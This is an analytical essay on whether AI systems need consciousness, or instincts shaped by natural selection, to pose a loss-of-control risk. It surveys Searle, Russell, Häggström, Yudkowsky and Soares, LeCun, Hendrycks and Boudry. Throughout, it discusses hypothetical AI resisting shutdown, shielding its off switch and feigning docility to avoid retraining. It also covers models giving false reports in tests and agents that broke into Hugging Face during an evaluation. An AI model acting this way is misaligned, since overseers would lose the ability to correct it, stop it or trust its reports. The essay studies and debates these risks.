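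Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money or marriage. Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Searle put machine computation in the same group as money. When Searle adds 2 and 2 in his head, he is computing whether or not anyone is watching. A pocket calculator only passes through electrical states, which people interpret as addition. In a passage that the blog New Savanna reproduces in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), Searle says that what happens in the calculator has no psychological reality at all.

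The philosopher Preston explains the reasoning behind this. Computation means handling symbols according to their form, but nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one, so nothing computes unless somebody treats it that way. This grants the computer less than the Chinese room argument does, since the man in the room really does shuffle symbols. If Searle is right, "the program is trying to win" describes the people watching as much as the program.

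Searle accepted that artificial minds might be possible. He pointed out that an artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart does not. Likewise, he argued, an artificial brain would have to duplicate the causal powers of a real one, perhaps in quite different materials, and a program that models a brain doesn't do that.

He also granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aircraft or plays chess, and that a person could easily program robots to kill every human in sight. But he argued that if people fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence, "the malicious motivation should be real", and that it can't be real without consciousness.

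Searle is right that psychological words can mislead. A driver may say that a car doesn't want to start, but it would be foolish to conclude that the car can feel resentment. A writer in Communications of the ACM similarly argued that AlphaGo, a program that has beaten the best human Go players, can have a goal without having a will. The writer added that nobody concludes that a printer producing one blank page after another is driven to consume every available resource.

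The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view through engineering in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes his blog post *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. Brooks thought people had confused real advances in one part of AI with the enormous task of building a sentient intelligence with a will. He noted that engineers had built winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone could make one land on a branch, as birds do, and that this took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools. He saw no prospect of a machine that could be "malevolent".

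Brooks made a forecast, so later progress can count against him in a way it can't against Searle. Twelve years on, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If "intentionality" means effective pursuit of an outcome, he greatly underestimated progress, at least for work done on a computer. Nobody knows how to check his forecast if the word means conscious purpose.

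### The missing premise

Searle's argument against the danger has roughly this form:

1. A computer only runs a program, and running a program does not produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness there is no real motivation.
3. So a superintelligent computer would have no real motivation, malicious or otherwise.
4. So a superintelligent computer would not, by itself, be a danger to humanity.

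The opening premise is a little stronger than what Searle claimed in his letter. Even if running a program does not guarantee a mind, a particular computer might still have one for another reason, such as the physical properties of its chips. A defender of the argument can reply that ordinary computers show no sign of this.

The larger gap is that Searle did not argue that a computer needs a real motive to be dangerous by itself. Without that premise, his conclusion that no computer is dangerous by itself does not follow, even if no computer has a real motive. He discussed a superintelligence that people fear because of its malice, and malice does require a real motive. But the argument that Bostrom and Omohundro developed does not mention malice, and Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because it can't play chess afterwards.

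The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) made this objection within weeks, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. He thought Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google, for example, had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without first needing to settle whether they were conscious.

Searle could answer that a car hitting a pedestrian is an accident, whereas Bostrom describes something that plans. Searle's killer robots are a better test, because they might also plan, and by his account they have no motives. He would attribute the killing to the real motives of whoever programmed them. That explanation works for a murderer who programs robots to kill, but not for Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner wanted profits and went bankrupt. To defend his conclusion, Searle would need to show that unconscious machines never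 do serious, planned harm unless a conscious person intends it, and the Chinese room argument doesn't address that.

The comparison with hearts has a similar weakness. O'Gorman points out that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a natural one does: it pumps, but it doesn't skip a beat in terror or wonder. Surgeons accept it because pumping is what the patient needs. A simulated heart can't move blood, but a computer running a planning program can choose effective actions, which is the ability that matters for loss of control. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that win actual games.

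### High-quality decisions and z-desires

Bostrom had tried from the start to keep consciousness out of the argument. MIRI quotes *Superintelligence*, where he calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, but said the question seemed irrelevant.

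Stuart Russell replied to Brooks and others, in a passage MIRI also quotes, that the concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well an action is expected to score on a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. People would presumably write this function, and they might leave out things they care about. Russell added that when a system optimises many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

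Suppose a program runs a factory and chooses how many tonnes of untreated waste, *w*, to release into a river each day, from 0 to 50. Treating waste slows production, so daily output is 100 + 2*w*. The objective counts only output, so the program sets *w* to 50, the maximum. If the owner subtracts 3 points for each tonne released, the score becomes 100 + 2*w* − 3*w* = 100 − *w*, and the program sets *w* to 0. The program feels nothing about the river in either case, and its behaviour changes only because the owner added a term to the formula.

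Russell made the same point with another example, which the neuroscientist VanRullen (2025) quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*. Someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race, then learns that it will also create a form of consciousness. Russell says the consciousness makes no difference to the prediction. He is right if the analyst has already worked out what the program will do. But nobody can work out the effects of a large neural network by reading its weights, so a forecaster may need indirect evidence.

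In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepted Searle's view of consciousness for the sake of argument and showed that it does not rule out a dangerous AI. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a copy would need internal structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström called z-beliefs and z-desires. The z stands for "zombie", philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing. If the person whose brain was copied can come to want something, such as the end of humanity, the copy can form the matching z-desire and act on it in the same way.

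Copying a whole brain is a remote prospect, so Häggström gave a second example, from computer chess. Like the game-playing machines that Wiener described, a chess program scores positions using adjustable weights. The program sets these weights by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win more often. It might come to assign a high value to doubled rooks (two rooks, one behind the other) on the c-file, the third column of the board, when the pawns have a certain structure.

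Suppose the program at first gives no special value to doubled rooks and has two good moves. One leads to a position worth 0.20, and the other, which doubles the rooks, to one worth 0.05. It plays the first. Suppose that tuning over thousands of practice games then adds 0.30 for doubled rooks in such positions. The second move is now worth 0.35, so the program plays it. It will do the same in similar positions, although no programmer told it to value rooks on the c-file.

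Searle would say that the program has no real desire to double its rooks. Häggström agrees to call it a z-desire, but the program still doubles its rooks on the c-file. He then applies this to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If a chess program can form a z-desire for doubled rooks because they help it win, a superintelligent system could form a z-desire to remove humanity because people might interfere with making paperclips, and this would be no less dangerous than a real desire.

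The example shows that a new functional goal can arise without consciousness or instruction. A system that threatens humanity would need much more than a chess program has, since a chess program represents only the board. Häggström's argument answers Searle's objection that such a system is impossible, but it does not show that one is likely.

### Stockfish and the dictionary

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, took the same position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their example is Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they observe Stockfish defending its pieces, laying traps and exploiting an opponent's mistakes, and choose to call this "wanting" to win. They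 tell the reader it is "between you and your dictionary" whether Stockfish really wants to win.

*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, defines the book's sense of wanting. An AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings like a person's. This functional definition of a goal separates Stockfish from the faulty printer. The printer stops if somebody takes the paper away, and it has no other way of producing blank pages.

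In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they doubt that steering needs consciousness. A sneeze involves both a muscle convulsion and a feeling, but in principle the right nerve signals could make a body without a brain go through the same convulsion and feel nothing. They think the machinery that carries out a thought is separate from the machinery that makes the thought feel like something. They cite calculators and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as machines that do such work without feeling anything, just as a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs.

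Yudkowsky and Soares also cite AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner. Roughly, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nothing in its one-line definition refers to awareness, so planning does not by definition require consciousness. But AIXI needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. A machine with limited time and memory might still need some mechanism that brings consciousness with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for that possibility.

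*Consciousness Still Matters*, a reply to the book in the online magazine The Hinternet, accuses Yudkowsky, Soares and others of something close to a "motte-and-bailey" retreat, which means making a bold claim and, when challenged, falling back on a modest one that is easier to defend. The bold claim here is that AI systems will probably develop malign intentions towards people. The modest one is that it makes no difference whether they have intentions. The essay dates this change to roughly the two years before it was published.

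The essayist argues that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious, though he or she does not accuse Yudkowsky of promising that they soon will. For the essayist, whether a machine doubts, understands, wills and imagines, as Descartes said a thinking thing does, "matters predictively", so a definition can't settle the question.

The charge of retreat does not fit the record well. Omohundro based his argument on an unfeeling chess robot in 2008, and Bostrom declined to assume consciousness in 2014. By February 2015 MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had listed the idea that dangerous AI must be malevolent as a common misconception. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book does not discuss machine consciousness at all and guess that a superintelligence would not be conscious. The essayist has a better case against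 some of the book's language. Kraus quotes its prediction of "an alien mechanical mind" with "strange alien purposes", and such phrases may well lead readers to picture a creature with feelings, whatever definition the website gives.

The claim about prediction is more important, because it would matter even if nobody had retreated. It could mean that real wanting affects behaviour in ways that functional goals do not, so two systems with the same functional goals and abilities could act differently because only one of them is conscious. Or it could mean that the dangerous functional goals, which are broad and persistent, never appear in a system that is not conscious. The example of Stockfish can't settle which is right, because its functional goal is so narrow.

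### Goals without a full mind

Philosophers have worked out several positions between "computers want things as people do" and "computers want nothing". The best known is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to do given those, and predicts that it will do it. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts its behavior from its parts and the laws of nature. Nobody could beat the chess program Stockfish by tracing currents through a chip, so its opponents assume that it is trying to win. Dennett defines anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system.

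That definition seems to make agency depend on the observer, which is close to what Searle had claimed about computers. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives it a more realist reading. He treats a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as the success of explanations using gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

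List defines an intentional agent as something that pursues goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to be brought about or ranks possible states. Neither definition includes feeling. In his account, free will also requires that the agent have alternatives to choose from and that its beliefs and desires control its actions. An AI system that met all three conditions would have free will in what he considers a practically useful sense.

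A critic might say that an AI system is an algorithm and only looks like an agent. List answers that one thing can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A person is a collection of cells, each of which Dennett called a mindless mechanism, but it can still be true that the person went out to vote. Similarly, describing a computer's circuits doesn't rule out a true description of its goals.

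List's test for control also works for Häggström's chess program, which values doubled rooks. Under the test, a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. If engineers reset the value of doubled rooks to zero, the program stops doubling them in positions where it used to. If they leave the value alone and change a few unimportant details of the position, the program still doubles them. These facts about the machine hold even if nobody describes it as wanting anything.

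Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, suggests another reason why the choice of description is not arbitrary. He replied to Searle that many facts depend on both the object and the observer. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food for people. An observer may decide whether to talk about a chess program's goals at all, but one who decides that Stockfish is trying to lose will get nearly every prediction wrong. Floridi thinks that digital systems can't think or know anything, so one can accept this point without believing in machine minds.

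Language models are harder to describe than chess programs. List considers the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, so that its words reveal no stable beliefs. He replies, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that training a network to predict text could still produce internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up across different prompts. A model might use these representations to serve whatever goal a user sets, so whether it has stable goals of its own is a separate empirical question.

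In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) tries to make that question answerable without first settling whether AI systems have minds. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, which are ways of relating to a proposition such as "it is hot outside", and people usually count them as mental states. Chalmers proposes a wider category, generalised propositional attitudes, that also covers the models and goals of simpler systems. A thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but he finds it plausible that it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

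If even a thermostat has a goal, having one isn't dangerous in itself. When someone opens a window, the thermostat can keep the heating on, but it can't close the window or lock the door to keep people out. A system becomes dangerous when it has many ways to overcome obstacles and its goal conflicts with what people want.

Chalmers cares about goals because of safety. Researchers who look inside a network may find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active, but both would be active for "kill humans" and for "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a record over time of the most relevant propositions in a system and its attitude to each. Nobody can yet produce a full log, but one would help people predict what a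 system will do even if they never agreed on whether it was conscious.

### What consciousness could change in a forecast

On an ordinary computer, a network's output depends on its weights, its input and any random numbers the software uses. If a conscious feeling also changed the output, the chip would produce a different result from the one its program specifies, and engineers could detect the error. So two computers that run the same system on the same input, with the same random numbers, will do the same thing even if only one is conscious. This counts strongly against the idea that real wanting affects behaviour in ways that functional goals and abilities don't already explain.

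Consciousness could still be useful as evidence, because forecasters don't know the functional goals of systems that nobody has built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all advanced systems are conscious. Among the conscious ones, 80 per cent have broad, persistent goals, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Systems with such goals resist shutdown 60 per cent of the time and systems without them 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a conscious system resists is

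0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

and for one that is not conscious it is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215

A forecaster who learns that a system is conscious should therefore raise the estimate from about 35 per cent to 49 per cent. But if the forecaster already knows that the system has broad, persistent goals, the estimate is 60 per cent whether or not the system is conscious. The Hinternet essayist could be right that consciousness matters for prediction in this sense if such a correlation exists, but nobody has measured one.

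VanRullen argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and does not depend on consciousness. He imagines a method that makes an existing AI conscious without making it more intelligent, and finds it hard to see how a catastrophe would follow. He assumes that nothing else about the system changes, which is the point in dispute, but he then considers what happens if something does.

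Consciousness might make a system safer, because a system that understood what pain was like might avoid hurting people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, believes that consciousness is the root of empathy and that computers without it are sociopaths. VanRullen thinks that consciousness is necessary for empathy but not sufficient, and he notes that conscious humans are responsible for nuclear weapons and global warming. Torturers also know what pain is like, so the protection would have to come from a disposition to avoid causing it, which is a functional goal.

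Another possibility is that some abilities require consciousness, which VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy", adapting a term from Ken Mogi. Companies competing to build superintelligence would then have to build conscious systems, perhaps without realising it. Consciousness and danger would occur together because both came with greater ability. This possibility is also the strongest argument for the view that broad, persistent goals never occur without real wanting. If conscious supremacy were true, Searle's argument would be reassuring for a different reason from the one he intended, because programs without consciousness would never become capable enough to be a threat.

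According to global workspace theory, a person is conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely to the parts that handle perception, memory, language and action. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, an essay from November 2026, mentions a structure in Anthropic's language model Claude that the company has compared to such a workspace. Without it, Claude can no longer reason across several steps. If the theory is right, this is some indirect evidence that a structure involved in consciousness is also important for planning. But the finding concerns what the structure does, so it is equally compatible with Häggström's picture of a system that has a z-workspace and feels nothing.

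The essay describes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's plan to build AI that is very unlikely to be conscious. Hoel expects this to help with safety because people could point out to such systems that they have no experiences and so no justification for putting their own interests first. Graziano, by contrast, wants to make machines conscious for the sake of safety. Hoel's argument assumes that a system will give up a goal once it learns that it has no moral claim to pursue it, but a paperclip maximiser could agree that it feels nothing and still go on making paperclips.

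VanRullen also considers a conscious AI that would otherwise be harmless but might turn on people if they mistreated it. Besides awareness, such a system would need experiences that were good or bad for it and a tendency to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares think conscious AI systems would deserve rights and good treatment whether or not they were dangerous, but would still expect a conscious superintelligence to have goals that conflict with people's goals.

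Nobody can currently use any of these possible links in a forecast because, as VanRullen acknowledges, there is no reliable way to tell how conscious an AI system is. Asking the system doesn't help much, since language models learn from human writing and will talk about feelings whether or not they have any. Functional goals are also hard to find in a large network, but researchers can at least test for them by putting an obstacle in a system's way and seeing what it does.

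## The objection that machines have only the purposes people give them

Some people who doubt that AI would resist control accept that machines can have functional goals, and do not care whether machines are conscious. They ask where a dangerous goal would come from. They argue that evolution made people want to survive and get their way, whereas a machine has only the purposes that its makers and users give it. Arthur Samuel made this point about machines to Norbert Wiener in 1960. The objection has three main versions. The first is that AI never went through natural selection, which gave animals their survival instinct. The second is that an AI system does nothing until somebody gives it an instruction. The third compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people breed to be useful and obedient.

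### Instincts that AI never evolved

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolutionary history. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have more offspring. But in their view it is only a means, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't itself create a wish to dominate. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival as an instinct. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun concluded that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

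Zador and LeCun added that even evolved intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that machines can have purposes but reaches the same conclusion. Following Wiener, he explains purpose as a kind of control, in which a system compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. He treats intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal must come from elsewhere. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Natural selection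 tied human reasoning to goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but Pinker regards this link as particular to one species of primate.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from final goals. He and Pinker disagree about what happens once somebody gives a very capable system a goal.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument about this between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from the comments under a Facebook post about the article. Russell described a robot in a very simple world whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. As with the robot that disables its own off switch, the best policy includes pressing the button, although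 nobody has given the robot a survival instinct, a desire for power or any hatred of people.

Zador replied that this was a solution only in the sense that 642 and −638 are a solution to *X* + *Y* = 4. A real robot that attacked people, he said, would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built to protect them. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had claimed the result only for the world he had defined, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador had given good reasons to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but people would still lose control of a robot that shielded its off switch.

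LeCun offered several other answers:

- The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent engineers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
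- A second machine, designed only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

He compared Russell's worry to predicting deaths from cars without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. Pinker similarly finds it incredible that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it.

These are serious arguments, but they no longer depend on evolution. LeCun had first said that a machine would have no reason to protect itself. He was now saying that engineers would build in something to outweigh that reason. Whether they would succeed is an engineering question, and LeCun and Russell disagreed about what engineers' record showed. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.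 He saw this as the normal way to correct a mistake, while Russell saw it as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users.

Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. He also worried that more powerful systems are better at exploiting a flawed objective and do more damage with each mistake, which leaves less time to correct it.

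Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, later pointed out a logical gap in the article's subtitle: even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that nothing else can. But in the same post, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, he said Zador and LeCun had raised one good question, which was why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power. He found the whole debate confused because nobody asked how likely a realistic objective was to do so.

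### Waiting for instructions

Near the end of the debate, LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained a system in advance to do well on some objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. In July 2026 the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, writing in the online magazine Persuasion, rejected the idea that future AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals" independently of human direction. He described prompting a chatbot as the latest form of programming, which has moved from machine-level instructions through languages such as Fortran to plain English. On this view, the person who writes the prompt supplies the purpose, as a programmer does.

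*What Does AI Want?*, an essay from the same month by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes Kaplan as writing that a superintelligent AI would only "sit there waiting for some input from us". In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote more bluntly that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

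Kaplan's description is accurate for a language model on its own, but less so for an agent, because the scaffolding around the model keeps sending it new text. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop's website working for the next year. Whenever a payment fails, a small program starts the agent and passes it the error report. In a sense the agent still waits for input, but no person has to provide any after the first instruction. Kaplan mentions asking his self-driving car to take him to the grocery store. The car works out which shop he means and drives there without further instructions.

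The length of the task also matters, because LeCun's coffee robot has a reason to protect itself only until it delivers the coffee. Suppose that in any hour there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will want to switch a system off. The chance of this happening during a task is then 0.1 per cent if the task lasts an hour, about 2.4 per cent if it lasts a day (1 − 0.999<sup>24</sup>) and more than 99.9 per cent if it lasts a year (1 − 0.999<sup>8760</sup>). A system that is good at year-long tasks must therefore have some way of coping with interruptions. This might be harmless, such as saving its work and resuming after a restart, but the fact that the system was idle before the task began doesn't guarantee that.

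If a system does nothing when idle, that rules out only the danger that it will form a plan by itself while nobody is using it. Writers on AI risk are mostly concerned with systems in use. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, were taking part in an evaluation that people had set up.

### Wild animals and domestic ones

Zador and LeCun assumed that AI does not undergo natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputed this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, some must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit some of the differences. AI systems differ, some spread while others disappear, and developers carry features over from one system to the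 next. Hendrycks expected competition to drive companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they could get, and he thought those agents would tend to deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They point out that dog breeding also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. Nobody does in the wild, where an animal that protects itself and gathers resources will leave more offspring in almost any circumstances. But a breeder on a farm chooses which animals reproduce, and may not breed one that bites its owner.

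A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population inherits a readiness to fight for food, and that these animals leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of fighters to non-fighters starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 in each generation, so after 100 generations more than 99 per cent of the population are fighters. If a breeder stops half of the fighters in each generation from breeding, the ratio is instead multiplied by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and after ten generations only about one animal in 39,000 is a fighter.

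But the breeder has to be able to spot the fighters, and the more the trait helps them reproduce, the larger the share the breeder must catch. If fighters leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, the trait still spreads unless the breeder catches more than about 9 per cent of them. If they leave twice as many, the breeder must catch more than half.

AI training is even further from life in the wild, because most of the selection does not act on whole systems. When a model gives a poor answer in training, the training algorithm adjusts its weights rather than deleting the model. A pattern in the weights lasts because it contributed to outputs that scored well, regardless of whether the model would have tried to avoid deletion. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole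 systems facing survival pressures".

Developers also choose which finished models to release and which to build on. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Engineers make many of the changes between models deliberately, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch or borrow ideas from other companies. Wild animals, by contrast, mostly inherit small, undirected changes from their parents.

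Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also accept that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

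Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors. It has so many uses that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail, and developers do not understand well how their networks work. They answer that breeders knew nothing of genes either for most of history. That is true, but they also mention that breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong and produced poisonous varieties of potato. A mistake that produced an AI system able to resist being discarded would be harder to correct than a poisonous potato, which a farmer can throw away.

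Boudry and Friederich's paper is a strong reply to Hendrycks, with good reasons to doubt that market competition alone will breed a survival instinct into AI. But they explicitly exclude instrumental convergence from its scope, so they do not address Russell's coffee robot. That robot protects itself because somebody assigned it a task, and it would do so even without competitors.

### Narrow goals and systems made of many models

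In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry extends the argument by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has drives that persist across contexts and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to stay alive. A digital system, such as the chess program he and Friederich had used as their example, has narrow, short-sighted targets tied to a context and no idea of a self. Boudry thinks almost every story of AI takeover depends on mistaking the narrow kind of goal for the evolved kind.

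An AI agent doesn't fit either description well. Its goal comes from an instruction and may end with the task, as Boudry would expect. On a long task, though, the agent may have to take account of people, servers and its own limits. Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote that developers would have strong incentives to build systems with "situational awareness", meaning they know what they are and how they came about. They added that people would have to regard such systems as agents in something closer to the human sense.

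Séb Krier, who works at Google, made a similar objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for governing AI that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway growth in AI abilities and verify that both keep to the ban. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on making AI safe. Boudry quotes Krier's objection to the assumption that AI abilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own".

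In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Project's members asked how else anybody was supposed to talk about AI behaviour. They wrote that staff at the leading AI companies routinely speak of a model's motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. They added that Krier was mistaken if he thought they were predicting a single AI with a single set of goals, since their scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

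Boudry argues that the Project misread Krier, who was using "unitary" to describe each individual system. The question was whether any one system has goals coherent enough for people to treat it as a single agent. Boudry seems right about that, and a scenario with a thousand coherent agents does not answer the question. The Project's other point, an appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, is relevant. If people can predict a system's behaviour over a long period from a single aim, the system is coherent in the sense that matters for control. Researchers would have to test real systems to find out whether they are coherent in this way.

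Drexler gives a reason to expect that they will not be. Developers increasingly build what he calls compound AI systems, in which dozens of specialised models may start up on demand, do a brief job and stop. Boudry quotes him as saying that such a system contains "no persistent, unified entity". If no model runs for more than a few minutes, it is hard to see which of them would have survival as a goal.

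However, a goal can outlast the people or models that carry it out. In the 2019 debate, Russell described fossil-fuel companies as having a fixed objective, profit. He said that they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that defeated everyone else. Employees join and leave such a company, and few of them need to care about its aims outside working hours. In a compound AI system, a shared record of the task could likewise preserve the goal, with each short-lived model reading it, doing some work and adding a note for the next one. In Drexler's design, people can inspect the record and limit what each model may do, which makes the system easier to control but doesn't remove its goal.

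### Deception and human writing

In tests, language models have given false information about what they were doing, which looks like evidence of a hidden motive. Boudry thinks this interpretation rests on a misunderstanding of deception. In biology, deception means sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's own survival or reproduction. It does not require conscious intent. A moth doesn't know that its wings mimic something else, but the genes for those wings become more common when the mimicry works, so the deception serves an interest. A deployed language model will not spread more widely because a user believed something false it said, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception, which he compares to a chatbot professing undying love.

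In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also explains why models can appear to scheme. Developers train them on text by people, who lie, scheme and threaten one another, so, he argues, a model will produce deceptive text in contexts where deception makes sense. He credits Krier with the observation that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say.

This explanation is plausible, but it poses a problem for Zador and LeCun's argument. AI systems did not go through natural selection, but they learned from an enormous record left by humans, who did. That record is full of characters who want to live, resent their masters and hide their plans. A model that has learned to continue such stories may continue one while it has access to a company's servers, and a copied motive could then do the same damage as an original one. The motive would have come from people,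 as Samuel insisted, but nobody would have chosen to put it there. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough if systems can mimic deceptive people.

Boudry's account of interests also covers only deployed models. In training, an answer that fools the person or program scoring it gets a higher score than it deserves. The model as a whole gains nothing, but the disposition to mislead becomes stronger because it worked, much as genes for camouflaged wings become more common in moths. Boudry replies that the real selection pressure is against deception, because AI companies retrain their models when they discover it. But they can only do this for deception they discover, so the direction of the pressure depends on how well they can detect it.

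Boudry and Friederich considered a cleverer kind of deception, in which a system works out what its developers are selecting for and pretends to be docile. They objected that this is close to circular, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. The objection works against the claim that selection will create selfishness, but it is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a system could pretend in order to protect any goal that retraining would remove, including one that has nothing to do with itself. Boudry and Friederich allowed that such a system could cause a catastrophe, and denied only that natural selection would be to blame.

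### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. (This Müller is not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon about orthogonality.) The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Tierra, an experiment that Boudry describes from the paper, is a small-scale example of an ecosystem scenario. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a computer. Parasites, deception and arms races appear among them, though nobody selects for them.

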